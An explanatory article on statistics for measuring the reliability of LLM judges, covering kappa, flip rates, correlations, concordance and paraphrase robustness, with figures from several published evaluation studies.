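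Norman and colleagues found an extreme case in RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,981 pairs, each with one preferred answer. The standard way of loading it puts every preferred answer in slot A. If a judge picks A on a share a of the pairs, its agreement with the answer key is a. The key is always A, so chance agreement is a × 1 + (1 − a) × 0, which is also a. κ is therefore 0 for every judge that makes any mistakes. For a judge that makes none, κ is 0/0, which is undefined.

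After the position of the preferred answer was randomised, the κ values of the 21 judges ranged from 0.616 to 0.898. Raw agreement would have been even more misleading with the original ordering, because a judge that always picked the first answer would have scored 100%.

### 98% agreement and a kappa of zero

The same effect can appear when people check whether a paraphrase kept its meaning. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva used a language model to rewrite their moral dilemmas and had two reviewers check 100 of the rewrites. When asked whether the rewrite had changed the feature it was supposed to change, one reviewer said yes to all 100 and the other to 98. They agreed on 98% of cases, but κ was 0.00 and α was −0.01. When asked whether the rewrite preserved the core conflict, both said yes every time, so κ was undefined.

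A κ of 0 describes those reviewers poorly. But at least one of the paper's low κ values reflects real disagreement, although the paper attributes them all to the kappa paradox. On whether a rewrite had introduced unintended changes, the reviewers agreed 75% of the time and κ was −0.04. One reviewer flagged 19 dilemmas and the other flagged 8, and 75% agreement means they flagged only one in common, compared with the 1.5 expected by chance. They agreed that most rewrites were clean, but not on which ones had a problem, which is what the check was meant to find. AC1 for the same answers is about 0.67, which would hide this disagreement.

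In Gwet's own example, two raters classified 125 people as positive or negative and agreed on 94.4% of them, yet Scott's pi, a close relative of α, was −0.03. Gwet considers this result counterintuitive, and AC1 is 0.94. But one rater called two people negative, and the other called five different people negative. Agreement was therefore excellent if the positives matter most, but absent if the study is meant to find the negatives.

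κ is also fragile when one label is rare. In two of the moral-dilemma checks, one reviewer approved 99 rewrites and the other 95. On whether the text was coherent, they both rejected one particular rewrite, and κ was 0.32. On whether it passed overall, they had no rejections in common, and κ was −0.02. One shared rejection made the whole difference, so a κ from a lopsided table needs a wide confidence interval.

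### Kappa deflation

Norman and colleagues make a strong recent case for correcting agreement for chance. They compared judges with human labels and measured kappa deflation, which is exact-match agreement minus κ. On MT-Bench, it ranged from 33.8 to 41.3 percentage points across all 21 judges, with a mean of 38.6. They conclude that raw agreement makes judges look much better than they are, and recommend κ or α as the headline figure.

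If both figures cover the same items, the gap follows from the formula:

pₒ − κ = (1 − pₒ) × pₑ / (1 − pₑ)

This gap is positive for any imperfect judge whenever chance agreement is above zero, so finding one for every judge follows from the arithmetic, as the authors acknowledge. Only the size of the gap could be informative, and on MT-Bench that size combines two adjustments.

Gemini 3.1 Pro had an exact match of 0.849 and a κ of 0.511. The exact-match figure leaves out items that people called a tie, but κ includes them. Norman and colleagues put chance agreement at about one third because people's labels split roughly evenly between A, B and tie. Correcting 0.849 for chance gives (0.849 − 0.333) / (1 − 0.333) = 0.77, well above 0.511.

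A κ of 0.511 with chance agreement of one third corresponds to an observed agreement of about 0.674. Counting the ties lowers agreement from 0.849 to 0.674, and correcting for chance lowers it from 0.674 to 0.511, so each accounts for roughly half of the 33.8-point gap. The figures also imply that Gemini 3.1 Pro declared a tie on only about a third of the items that people called ties, which is a real weakness but unrelated to chance.

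When both raters have the same label shares, chance agreement is lowest if the labels are evenly split, at 0.33 for three labels and 0.50 for two. It rises as the labels become less even, reaching 0.74 in the lopsided 200-pair table. This contradicts Norman and colleagues' explanation for the larger gap on MT-Bench, which is that balanced labels raise chance agreement.

The mean gap between raw agreement and κ on RewardBench was only about 10 points because the judges made fewer mistakes there. When two labels are balanced, chance agreement is one half, so the gap equals the judge's error rate. GPT-5.4 matched the RewardBench key on 94.0% of pairs, so its κ should be 0.88, and the published figure is 0.879.

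The JudgeBench figures don't fit as well. Gemini 3.1 Pro's exact match of 0.964 and κ of 0.841 imply chance agreement of 0.77, while Kimi K2.5's 0.864 and 0.720 imply 0.51. Both judges worked from the same answer key and matched it on most items, so their chance agreement can't be that far apart. For at least one of them, exact match and κ probably cover different sets of verdicts, for example because one measure excludes unreadable answers and the other counts them as wrong. Gemini 3.1 Pro is ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 on exact match (0.964 to 0.956) but behind it on κ (0.841 to 0.875), so the choice of measure affects the ranking.

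## How is consistency measured when the judge gives scores?

When a judge grades one answer at a time, its scores can change by a little or a lot. Some measures of consistency account for the size of the change, while others depend only on whether the answers stay in the same order. The same two sets of scores can therefore be perfectly consistent by one measure and completely inconsistent by another.

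Suppose a judge gives five answers the scores 3, 5, 6, 8 and 9, then gives paraphrased versions of them 4, 6, 7, 9 and 10. Every score has risen by one point and the order hasn't changed.

In a second test, a judge gives nine of ten answers a 9 and the other a 10. After the paraphrase, it again gives nine 9s and one 10, but the 10 goes to a different answer.

| Measure | Every score rises by 1 | The single 10 moves |
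|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0% | 80% |
| Mean absolute difference | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Mean squared difference | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Flip rate at a pass mark of 7 | 20% | 0% |
| Pearson correlation | 1 | −0.11 |
| Spearman correlation | 1 | −0.11 |
| Kendall's tau-b | 1 | −0.11 |
| Intraclass correlation, consistency version | 1 | −0.11 |
| Intraclass correlation, agreement version | 0.92 | −0.13 |
| Lin's concordance coefficient | 0.90 | −0.11 |

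### Exact match and the size of the differences

Exact match is the share of items whose score stays the same, so one minus exact match is a flip rate for scores. The mean absolute difference is the average size of the change, whether up or down. The mean squared difference averages the squares of the changes, so one change of three points counts as much as nine changes of one point.

None of these shows the direction of the change, which takes the plain average with its sign. That average is +1 in the first example and 0 in the second. It also splits the mean squared difference into two parts:

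Mean squared difference = (average signed change)² + variance of the changes

In the first example, the whole of the 1.0 comes from the shift. In the second, the whole of the 0.2 comes from scatter.

Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, used both exact match and the mean absolute difference. They kept the graded answer the same and changed other parts of the prompt, for example by listing the scoring criteria from 5 down to 1 or by replacing the numbers 1 to 5 with letters or Roman numerals. When they reordered the criteria or relabelled the scores, GPT-4o changed between 16% and 28% of its scores, depending on the alteration and the benchmark, and the mean absolute difference was between 0.16 and 0.34 points. When they added a model answer labelled as worth 5, it changed about 46% of its scores, with a mean absolute difference of 0.56 on one benchmark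 and 0.72 on another. Some of these scores might have changed even without the alterations, because the temperature of 0 they used doesn't remove all noise.

Dividing the mean absolute difference by the flip rate gives the average change among the scores that changed. For GPT-4o with the criteria reversed on BiGGen Bench, a set of answers with their own scoring criteria, that is 0.289 / 0.236, or about 1.2 points, so most of the changes were a single point.

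Two judges can be similar on one measure and differ on the other. With the added model answer, Mistral-Small-24B changed 35% of its scores on BiGGen Bench and Qwen3-32B changed 38%. But the mean absolute difference was 0.41 for Mistral-Small-24B and 0.77 for Qwen3-32B, so when a score changed, it moved by about 1.1 points on average for Mistral-Small-24B and 2.0 for Qwen3-32B. A model answer gives the judge new information, so some of these changes may be improvements.

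Exact match depends on how fine the scale is, because a judge can miss by a point more easily when scoring from 1 to 100 than from 1 to 5. But judges don't use a fine scale evenly. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, asked GPT-4o for scores from 1 to 99 on MT-Bench. It gave each multiple of five an average probability of 0.036 and each neighboring number only 0.002. Its scores therefore match more often than they would if it used all 99 values evenly.

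### When absolute and squared differences disagree

A judge that compares two answers can also give a graded result, such as a strong or a slight preference. Wang, Zhang and Choi calculate this preference from the probabilities the model assigns to each possible verdict. They show the judge each pair in both orders, then take the absolute and squared differences between the two preferences.

On MT-Bench, GPT-4o had to choose between two verdicts, "first is better" and "second is better". The paper tested it with and without a written explanation before the verdict:

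| GPT-4o on MT-Bench | Mean absolute difference | Mean squared difference |
|---|---|---|
| With explanation | 0.108 | 0.100 |
| Without explanation | 0.132 | 0.056 |

The absolute difference makes the judge look slightly steadier with the explanation, while the squared difference makes it look much less steady. The two measures can disagree like this when one judge makes a few large changes and another makes many small ones. Suppose judge A reverses its score completely, a change of 1.0, on 10 of 100 pairs, while judge B changes its score by 0.3 on 40 of them. Neither changes its score on the remaining pairs. Judge A then has a lower mean absolute difference than judge B (0.10 versus 0.12) but a higher mean squared difference (0.10 versus 0.036).

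Dividing the squared difference by the absolute difference gives the typical size of a change, with larger changes weighted more heavily. For GPT-4o, the ratio is 0.93 with the explanation and 0.42 without it. The figures suggest that a complete reversal counts as 1, so nearly every change with the explanation was close to complete. This is probably because the model is almost certain of its verdict after writing an argument for one answer. The average standard deviation of its verdict probabilities was 0.012 with the explanation and 0.114 without it.

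Wang, Zhang and Choi conclude that explanations make severe position bias more common. Neither measure is a flip rate, which counts how often the winner changes. If the preference for an answer falls from 0.55 to 0.45, the winner changes, but a fall three times as large, from 0.95 to 0.65, leaves the winner the same.

### Flips at a pass mark

Many users turn a score into a decision, such as accepting every answer that scores 7 or more. The flip rate at a pass mark is the share of items that move from one side of the mark to the other. In the first example, only the answer that went from 6 to 7 crosses the mark, so the rate is one in five.

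The number of flips depends on the pass mark. With a pass mark of 8, the same one-point rise would flip nothing, because no answer originally scored 7. In the second example, a pass mark of 7 gives no flips and a pass mark of 10 gives two. When all scores rise by one point, the items that flip are exactly those that were one point short of the mark, so a researcher can predict the number of flips by counting those items in the original scores. Pass and fail are categories, so kappa also applies to them, with the same problems when nearly everything passes.

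### Correlations ignore a uniform shift

The Pearson correlation measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. It is the covariance of the two sets divided by the product of their standard deviations. Spearman's correlation is the same calculation on ranks instead of scores, so it depends only on order. Kendall's tau-b also depends only on order, but it works by comparing pairs of items:

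τ_b = (C − D) / √((P − T₁)(P − T₂))

P is the number of pairs of items. C is the number of pairs that have the same order in both runs, and D is the number that have opposite orders. T₁ and T₂ are the numbers of pairs tied in the first and second runs, respectively.

The ten answers in the second example make 45 pairs. In each run, 36 of those pairs are ties between two 9s, and the other nine include the 10. The only pair that isn't tied in either run consists of the answer that scored 10 in the first run and the answer that scored 10 in the second, and its order reverses. So C is 0, D is 1 and τ_b is −1 / √(9 × 9) = −0.11.

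All three correlations are 1 in the first example because adding a point to every score keeps the answers in the same order and the relationship between the two sets of scores linear. The correlations are also unaffected by a change in spread. If scores of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 become 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10, all three are still 1, although the weakest answer has gained four points. This matters little if the scores are only used to find the best answers, but it matters a lot if there is a pass mark, because weak answers may now reach it.

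In a swap test or a list test, a correlation can also measure a lean towards one position, and the ideal value is then 0. Wang, Zhang and Choi had GPT-4o rank lists of answers and calculated Spearman's correlation between how far apart two answers were in the list and the judge's preference between them. On Nectar, a set of prompts with seven answers each, the size of the correlation was 0.118 when the judge ranked the list directly and 0.092 when it compared every pair before ranking the list. GPT-4o tended to favour earlier answers. Ranking directly was still more accurate, at about 86% against 82%.

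### Concordance and intraclass correlation

Lin's concordance coefficient measures how close the pairs of scores are to being equal, instead of how close they are to any straight line:

Concordance = 2s₁₂ / (s₁² + s₂² + (m₁ − m₂)²)

s₁₂ is the covariance of the two sets of scores, s₁² and s₂² are their variances, and m₁ and m₂ are their means. In the first example, the covariance and both variances are 4.56 and the means differ by 1, so the result is 9.12 / 10.12 = 0.90. In the example with the narrower spread, it is 8 / 14 = 0.57.

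The coefficient also equals one minus the ratio of the mean squared difference to the same denominator, which is the mean squared difference one would expect if the two sets were unrelated. Krippendorff's alpha has the same structure. The effect of a shift therefore depends on how spread out the scores are. A one-point rise lowers the coefficient by 0.10 in the first example, where the variance is 4.56, but would lower it by 0.50 if the variance were 0.5.

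The intraclass correlation estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from real differences between items. It works with any number of runs and has several versions. With two runs, the consistency version is 2s₁₂ / (s₁² + s₂²), which leaves out the difference in means, so a uniform shift doesn't change it. A change in spread lowers it, to 0.80 in the example above. The agreement version includes the difference in means and is almost identical to Lin's coefficient when there are many items. If a study reports an "intraclass correlation" without naming the version, readers can't tell whether adding one point to every score in one run would lower it.

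Comparing concordance with Pearson's correlation helps to separate scatter from shifts. In the *Judge Reliability Harness* tests, GPT-4o scored student essays from 1 to 6, with these results for two of the alterations:

| GPT-4o on student essays | Concordance | Pearson | Spearman | Mean absolute difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrased essays | 0.744 | 0.963 | 0.973 | 0.600 |
| One of three layout changes | 0.741 | 0.856 | 0.829 | 0.700 |

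Concordance is almost the same for the paraphrases and the layout change. The scores kept nearly the right order under the paraphrases, and most of the loss of concordance came from a shift in the scores or a change in their spread, whereas more of the loss under the layout change came from scatter.

Each of these tests used only ten essays and compared the judge's scores with the expected scores, not with the judge's own earlier scores. A judge that always scored a point too low would do badly even if its scores never changed. When GPT-4o scored unaltered copies of essays, its mean absolute difference was 0.933, higher than the 0.600 for paraphrases, so rewording can't be responsible for most of the 0.600.

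### McDonald's omega

Schroeder and Wood-Doughty (2024), in *Can You Trust LLM Judgments?*, borrowed omega, a coefficient used in psychological testing to check whether the items in a test all measure the same trait. They replaced the items with repeated runs of one judge. Three small open models each chose the best of five answers to each of 55 questions, and did this 100 times with only the random seed changing. Like the repeat flip rate, omega here measures stability on identical input, with no swap or paraphrase.

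The formula is:

ω = (Σλᵢ)² / ((Σλᵢ)² + Σθᵢᵢ + 2Σθᵢⱼ)

λᵢ is the loading of run i, meaning how strongly that run reflects the judgment that all the runs share. θᵢᵢ is the variance of that run's error, and θᵢⱼ is the covariance between the errors of two runs. Schroeder and Wood-Doughty assume that the errors are independent, so the last term is zero. Omega is then the share of variance in the total of all the runs that comes from the shared judgment. It comes from covariances, so a run that scored everything a point higher would not lower it.

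Because omega describes the total of all the runs, it grows with their number. If every run is equally good and any two runs have a correlation of r, the formula reduces to:

ω = nr / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With 100 runs, an omega of 0.99 requires a correlation of only about 0.50 between one run and another. The average of those runs is very reliable, but someone who runs the judge once gets a much less reliable score.

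At temperatures above 0, the published omegas range from 0.42 to 0.80. Under the simplified formula, even 0.80 would mean a correlation of only about 0.04 between runs. Either these judges were close to random or the figures come from a stricter version of omega, since the study's software package offers more than one version. The estimates are also fragile because the model has to estimate a loading for each of the 100 runs from far fewer questions.

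The judges gave their verdicts as letters from A to E, but omega is calculated from numbers. Coding the letters as 1 to 5 would make a change from A to E four times as large as a change from A to B, though both just replace one answer with another. This problem wouldn't arise if the judges gave scores.

At temperature 0, omega was 1 for every judge and benchmark. Schroeder and Wood-Doughty don't take this as proof of reliability, because the draw that a judge repeats may be unrepresentative.

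### Scores near the ceiling

The second example, in which almost every answer gets a 9, resembles some real benchmarks. Ayyagari's four judges also scored the ten models' answers to the MT-Bench questions from 1 to 10, ten times each. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a mean score of 9.58. Any score below 10 is at least one point short, so at least 58% of its scores must have been 10.

Scores that are close together inflate exact match and make correlations unstable. If a judge gives every answer a 10 in both runs, exact match is 100% and every correlation is undefined (0/0).

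Ayyagari instead compared two models' scores on each question and measured how often the higher scorer changed between runs. A change from a lead to a tie counted as much as a full reversal. MT-Bench questions have two turns. The main figures use the first turn because the judges scored the second without seeing the first.

| Judge | Mean score | Lead changed between runs, first turn |
|---|---|---|
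| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.90 | 0.74% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9.58 | 5.39% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8.33 | 12.15% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.64 | 14.71% |

The ceiling may have lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate, since two models that both score 10 stay tied unless a score drops. But it can't explain the whole table, because Claude Haiku 4.5 had room to vary and hardly did. The two-point gap between the most generous and the strictest judge is also a uniform shift, which correlations miss. It would matter to anyone comparing MT-Bench scores from studies with different judges.

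### Stable rankings over unstable items

A leaderboard ranks systems by their average score or win rate, and averaging cancels much of the random change in individual scores. Suppose a judge rescores 100 answers from one system, and each score has a 10% chance of rising by a point and a 10% chance of falling by one. Exact match would be about 80%, but the system's average would typically move by about 0.045 points. If the next system's average is 0.3 points away, the two will almost certainly stay in the same order.

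A correlation over items can differ greatly from a correlation over systems. The correlation over items also depends on whether the items come from one system or several. Suppose a judge gives a weak system's three answers 3, 4 and 5, and a strong system's answers 7, 8 and 9. After a paraphrase, the scores are 5, 4 and 3 for the weak system and 9, 8 and 7 for the strong one. The correlation is −1 within each system, but 0.71 over all six answers, because the gap between the systems hasn't changed. The system averages are still 4 and 8, so the ranking of the systems is also unchanged.

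Ayyagari's rankings on Arena-Hard, which come from win rates rather than scores, show that a judge can change its individual verdicts more often and still rank the top models more consistently. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a much higher repeat flip rate than Claude Haiku 4.5, yet its top one, top three and top five models were the same in all ten runs. Claude Haiku 4.5's top five differed in 36% to 56% of the pairs of runs, depending on how ties are broken, because two models were almost level around fifth place. The average tau-b between two runs of the same judge was between 0.90 and 0.98.

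Different judges agreed less. Tau-b between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 0.64, and with Claude Sonnet 4.6 it was 0.42, so the judges put about 8 and 13 of the 45 pairs of models in opposite orders, respectively. With so few models, the 0.42 isn't statistically different from zero (p = 0.11). A length limit cut off about 13% of the Arena-Hard answers, and the judges may have treated unfinished answers differently. On AlpacaEval 2, where few answers were cut off, tau-b between judges was 0.87 to 0.96.

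Averaging over items doesn't cancel a score change that always goes in the same direction. If a judge takes half a point off every answer written in a certain layout, the systems that use that layout will drop in the ranking no matter how many questions the benchmark has. With ten models, each swapped pair lowers tau-b by about 0.04, so swapping first and second place lowers it as much as swapping ninth and tenth.

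## How do the measures change when the wording is paraphrased?

Two answers can be swapped in only one way, and if the verdict flips, the judge is favouring either the first slot or the second. Paraphrasing can produce any number of versions of a text, none of which is the natural opposite of the original. Researchers therefore have to decide how to combine the verdicts on several versions, and they need a different way to describe the direction of any change.

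### Counting flips across several versions

Suppose a judge marks 100 answers as pass or fail, then marks five paraphrases of each. On 80 answers, all six verdicts match. On 15 answers, one paraphrase gets a different verdict from the other five texts. On the last five, the original gets one verdict and all its paraphrases get the other. There are three common ways to summarise this:

- **Original against each version.** The judge contradicts its verdict on the original in 15 × 1 + 5 × 5 = 40 of 500 comparisons, or 8%.
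- **All pairs of versions.** Six texts make 15 pairs, and a five-to-one split puts 5 of them in disagreement. With 20 such answers, that is 100 of 1,500 pairs, or 6.7%.
- **Any-flip rate.** At least one paraphrase changes the verdict on 20 of the 100 answers, or 20%.

The first summary suits a benchmark with an official wording, because published scores use that wording. The second treats the original as one phrasing among many, so an unusual original counts no more than an unusual paraphrase. Krippendorff's alpha uses this second summary as its observed disagreement and can correct it for chance.

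The any-flip rate depends on how many paraphrases the researcher writes, just as the waver fraction grows with the number of repeat runs. If each paraphrase has an independent 5% chance of changing the verdict, five paraphrases give an any-flip rate of 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. If the same 5% of items flip on every paraphrase, the rate stays at 5%.

| Paraphrases per item | Average flip rate | Any-flip rate, independent flips | Any-flip rate, same items every time |
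|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 3 | 5% | 14% | 5% |
| 5 | 5% | 23% | 5% |
| 10 | 5% | 40% | 5% |
| 20 | 5% | 64% | 5% |

An any-flip rate therefore can't be interpreted without the number of versions. Comparing it with the average rate, though, shows whether a few items account for most of the flips. In the example, an average rate of 8% would give an any-flip rate of 34% if flips were independent. The actual any-flip rate is 20%, which means that some answers flip repeatedly.

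### Which way did the verdicts move?

For a pass-or-fail judge, the change in the pass rate replaces the measure of lean towards a slot. Suppose 120 of 200 answers pass in their original wording. After a paraphrase, 20 of those fail and 8 that had failed now pass, so the pass rate falls from 60% to 54% and the flip rate is 14%. McNemar's test also applies here and gives (20 − 8)² / 28 = 5.1, so a paraphrase with no overall effect would rarely produce a split as uneven as 20 to 8.

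In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) tested judges that read a written safety policy and a record of an AI agent's actions, then call the behaviour safe or unsafe. In one test, they added irrelevant notes to the policy, such as a version number. GPT-5.4-mini changed 21 of 200 verdicts, 16 of them from safe to unsafe, so the share of unsafe verdicts rose by 5.5 percentage points. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed only seven verdicts, all from safe to unsafe.

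For a pairwise judge, the corresponding measure is the share of verdicts that favor one position. Padolsey, in *LLM Judges Are Unreliable*, a post for the Collective Intelligence Project, reports that eight models chose "Response B" about 61% of the time. Small changes to the prompt's phrasing or to the labels moved that preference by 5 to 10 percentage points or more. Under one labelling scheme, telling the judge to avoid position bias increased its preference for the second answer by over 5 points. As with win totals after a swap, these shifts give only a lower limit on how many verdicts changed.

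### Rewording the answer, the instructions or the policy

Studies use the term "paraphrase robustness" for three different tests. Rewording the answer tests whether style affects the verdict when the content stays the same. Rewording the instructions tests whether the verdict depends on how the developer phrased the request. Rewording the rubric or policy tests whether the judge applies the rule or reacts to its phrasing. A judge could pass any one of these tests and fail the other two.

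A study that paraphrases 1,000 answers tests 1,000 rewordings, because each answer gets its own paraphrase. A study that paraphrases the judge's instructions usually applies the same new version to every item, so even with 1,000 items it tests only one rewording. Another rewording might produce a very different flip rate.

Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Justice or Prejudice?*, mostly altered answers. Their framework, CALM, has a model rewrite an answer in a way that might sway a judge, for instance by making it longer or adding an invented citation. CALM reports two rates:

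- **Robustness rate:** the share of items on which the verdict after the alteration matches the judge's first verdict.
- **Consistency rate:** the share on which a second run on the unaltered input matches that first verdict.

The consistency rate minus the robustness rate equals the flip rate minus the repeat flip rate, so it estimates how much the alteration raises the flip rate above ordinary noise. In CALM's test that lengthened the worse answer in each pair, GPT-4o had a consistency rate of 0.998 and a robustness rate of 0.977, a difference of about two percentage points.

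Which answer researchers rewrite can affect the results more than how they rewrite it. Ye and colleagues also rewrote answers in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone. GPT-4o's robustness rate averaged 0.42 when they rewrote the better answer and 0.98 when they rewrote the worse one, which gives the published average of 0.699. Rewriting the worse answer in a tone the judge dislikes rarely changes the verdict, because that answer was already losing.

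Whether 0.42 is a failure depends on what the judge is meant to assess. In one case, an answer to a question about dictionary pages was rewritten to scold the reader angrily, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet then preferred the other answer because of the confrontational tone. Many people would agree with that choice if they were judging helpfulness, but not if they were judging correctness.

The *Judge Reliability Harness*, from the research organisation RAND, mainly reports how often the judge's scores match the expected ones, not a flip rate. A judge that gets the original wrong but the paraphrase right therefore passes, although its verdict has flipped. With yes-or-no labels, a judge that is right on 90% of originals and 80% of paraphrases could have a flip rate anywhere from 10% to 30%.

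Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest paraphrase result, 40% on the ten student essays, which is probably four matches out of ten. The judges did better on two benchmarks with yes-or-no verdicts, as expected from a coarser scale.

### When a paraphrase changes the meaning

Language models write most of the paraphrases in these tests, and some paraphrases change the meaning. Suppose 10% do, and half of those also change the correct verdict. A perfect judge would then correctly flip its verdict on 5% of the paraphrases. With five independent paraphrases per item, its any-flip rate (the share of items with at least one flip) would be about 23%.

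In general, if b is the share of paraphrases that change the meaning,

Observed flip rate = (1 − b) × f + b × g

where f is the flip rate on sound paraphrases and g is the flip rate on the faulty ones. With b = 10%, f = 4% and g = 50%, the observed rate is 3.6% + 5% = 8.6%, more than twice the rate the researcher wants to know.

People can estimate b by checking a random sample of paraphrases, preferably without seeing the verdicts, since knowing that a verdict changed may lead them to look harder for a difference. Checking only the flipped items, as Cho and colleagues did, takes less work and shows what share of the flips are false alarms, but it misses paraphrases that should have changed the verdict and didn't.

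Ye and colleagues had five people review their altered answers. By majority vote, 7.2% of the lengthened answers also contained an unintended change. GPT-4o changed its verdict on only 2.3% of the lengthened answers, so faulty rewrites could account for every changed verdict. The reviewers found unintended changes in 3% to 7% of the emotional rewrites, far too few to explain why GPT-4o's verdict changed on more than half of the better answers.

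Ludwick and Hsiao divide the validity of a test into three questions, using "recipe" for a type of change together with its expected effect on the score:

1. Does the recipe suit what this judge is supposed to measure?
2. Does the rewritten text make the change that the recipe describes?
3. Does the expected effect hold for this particular text?

Their tool, SANE, has an AI agent design recipes for each judge, while the *Judge Reliability Harness* applies a fixed set. They compared the two on judges of faithfulness, fluency, coherence, professionalism and toxicity. Three runs of GPT-5.2 voted on each question.

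| Share that passes | SANE | Judge Reliability Harness |
|---|---|---|
| Recipe suits the judge | 0.812 | 0.714 |
| Text makes the change, if the recipe suits | 0.708 | 0.860 |
| Expected effect holds, if both of the above | 0.987 | 0.986 |
| All three | 0.568 | 0.606 |

About four in ten candidate tests failed with each tool. The fixed recipes were more often unsuitable, while the tailored ones were harder to carry out. A model made all of these decisions, and Ludwick and Hsiao acknowledge that human reviewers would give an independent estimate of its mistakes.

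SANE produced 77 groups of tests in which most of the sampled cases were valid, and the harness produced 21. Of these, 31 of SANE's groups (40%) and 10 of the harness's (48%) found at least one fault, so SANE's tailored groups were more numerous but not individually better at finding faults. A group counts as finding a fault if even one of its cases fails, as in the any-flip rule.

Eleven models were also ranked as judges of faithfulness by the share of tests each passed. The Spearman correlation with a ranking based on human labels was 0.852 for SANE, which had 165 valid cases, and 0.100 for the harness, which had 55. Both sets included tests in which the score should move, so the result doesn't show that judges with stable verdicts are more accurate.

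Some studies knowingly mix rewordings that preserve meaning with ones that may not. *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI* (de Zarzà, de Curtò and colleagues, 2026) tested models that solve science problems, not judges, but the same issue arises. The team used eight versions of each problem. One is the unchanged original, and another adds contrasts with other scenarios, which they describe as not strictly meaning-preserving. The published stability rates are consistent with totals of 152 results, which is 19 problems times all eight versions. If the rates do include all eight, the unchanged problem probably raises them and the contrasting version lowers them.

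### Tests that should change the verdict

A judge that ignores the text will never change its verdict when a response is paraphrased. Researchers can detect such a judge with a control, a change that should alter the verdict. The *Judge Reliability Harness* includes one that rewrites a response to clearly violate the rubric while keeping its topic and structure.

Controls, where the verdict should change, need a separate measure because a high flip rate is good. Ye and colleagues include a test in which a model scrambles the logic of the better answer. Their appendix counts a changed verdict as correct, but their formula for the robustness rate counts unchanged verdicts. They report a robustness rate of 0.984 for GPT-4o, which could mean that it changed its verdict for nearly all the scrambled answers or for almost none, depending on which definition they applied.

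### Rewording a safety policy

Weng and colleagues combined repeat runs, checked rewordings and a control in one design. Their policy listed six kinds of unsafe behaviour. A language model reworded the policy in three ways that should not matter, by changing the sentence structure, changing the vocabulary, or moving an exception to the front of a rule.

Three annotators compared the reworded policies with the original on six points, including the strength of each obligation, its exceptions and the default verdict in unclear cases. A rewording counted as equivalent only if all three found all six points unchanged. 97% passed on the first attempt, and the researchers replaced the rest until they passed too. It is unclear whether every rewording was checked, because the researchers describe 500 annotated pairs, while three rewordings for each of 500 agent records would make 1,500.

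Even a strict check may miss a change in meaning. One example given as an equivalent change in vocabulary replaces "verified authorization" with "confirmed consent". But an employer can authorise the release of an employee's data without the employee's consent, so rules using the two phrases could lead to different verdicts.

The main measure is the excess flip rate, the flip rate under rewording minus the repeat flip rate. For the control, the researchers wrote a strict and a lenient policy covering the same six behaviours.

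| Judge | Repeat flip rate | Excess: structure | Excess: vocabulary | Excess: exception moved | Excess: all three | Flip rate, strict to lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.3% | −0.6% | 2.7% | 1.1% | 61.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.5% | 1.1% | 6.4% | 3.6% | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 5.0% | 1.2% | 0.6% | 9.1% | 3.5% | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 10.4% | 5.8% | 6.6% | 7.6% | 35.0% |
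| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% | 0.0% | −1.5% | −0.8% | −0.8% | 59.0% |

Subtracting the noise changes the ranking of the judges. GPT-5.4-mini changed about 7.9% of its verdicts after a rewording and Claude Haiku 4.5 about 4.3%, but most of GPT-5.4-mini's changes would have happened without the rewording. The figures for Gemini 3 Flash cover only readable verdicts. Counting the unreadable ones as flips would raise its excess over the noise from 7.6% to 26.6%.

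Subtracting the full repeat flip rate may overcorrect for noise in the noisier judges. Weng and colleagues use the majority of three runs as the verdict on the original policy, while the repeat flip rate compares single runs with each other. A majority varies less than a single run, so noise alone causes fewer flips when a run is compared with a majority. If a judge has a small chance of changing its verdict on each of many items, the correct amount to subtract could be little more than half the repeat flip rate. GPT-5.4-mini's true excess might then be closer to 4% than to 1%.

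In one case, an agent had republished copyrighted public-health material. DeepSeek V3.2 called this safe in all three runs with the original policy and again when the policy's sentence structure changed. It called the same behaviour unsafe when the vocabulary changed and when the exception moved, because the agent hadn't verified its authorization to share the content.

Weng and colleagues conclude that judges respond to meaningful and meaningless changes "with comparable strength", but the control doesn't support this. Switching from the strict to the lenient policy flipped 32% to 71% of verdicts, and 515 of the 516 flips went from unsafe to safe. No rewording came close to that. The conclusion fits better with two smaller changes of meaning they also tested, such as weakening "must not" to "should avoid". For Claude Haiku 4.5, these produced excess flip rates of 4.9% and 6.8%, close to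 the 6.4% for merely moving an exception.

Rewording changed the judges' verdicts on clear cases as well as on borderline ones, where a flip is understandable. One of the two benchmarks has a strict and a lenient human label for every record, and Weng and colleagues call a record clear if the two labels agree. On clear records the excess flip rate was 2.7% for GPT-5.4-mini, 3.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 3.7% for DeepSeek V3.2, about the same as on ambiguous ones.

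They also report that 18% to 43% of all flips were "unreasonable", meaning they occurred on clear records under an equivalent rewording. This share depends heavily on how many records are clear and how many rewordings are equivalent. For Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2, two-thirds of the labelled records were clear and three of the five rewordings were equivalent, so 40% of flips would be unreasonable if they were spread evenly. The actual shares were 31% and 43%. The measure also doesn't subtract noise, so a model can have unreasonable flips without having excess flips, as GPT-5.6 Sol does with a 31% share.

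Different judges mostly flipped on different records. For every pair of judges, the Jaccard index (the number of records on which both flipped divided by the number on which at least one did) was below 0.20, which is roughly what chance would produce. If two judges each flip on 20% of records at random, both flip on 4% and at least one on 36%, for an index of 0.11. A majority vote should therefore remove many of the flips. If three judges each flip independently on 5% of records, their majority verdict would change on only about 0.7%.

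The effect on overall results was modest but could matter in a close comparison. When the researchers recalculated safety scores with the reworded policies, 2.9% to 7.4% of records switched between pass and fail.

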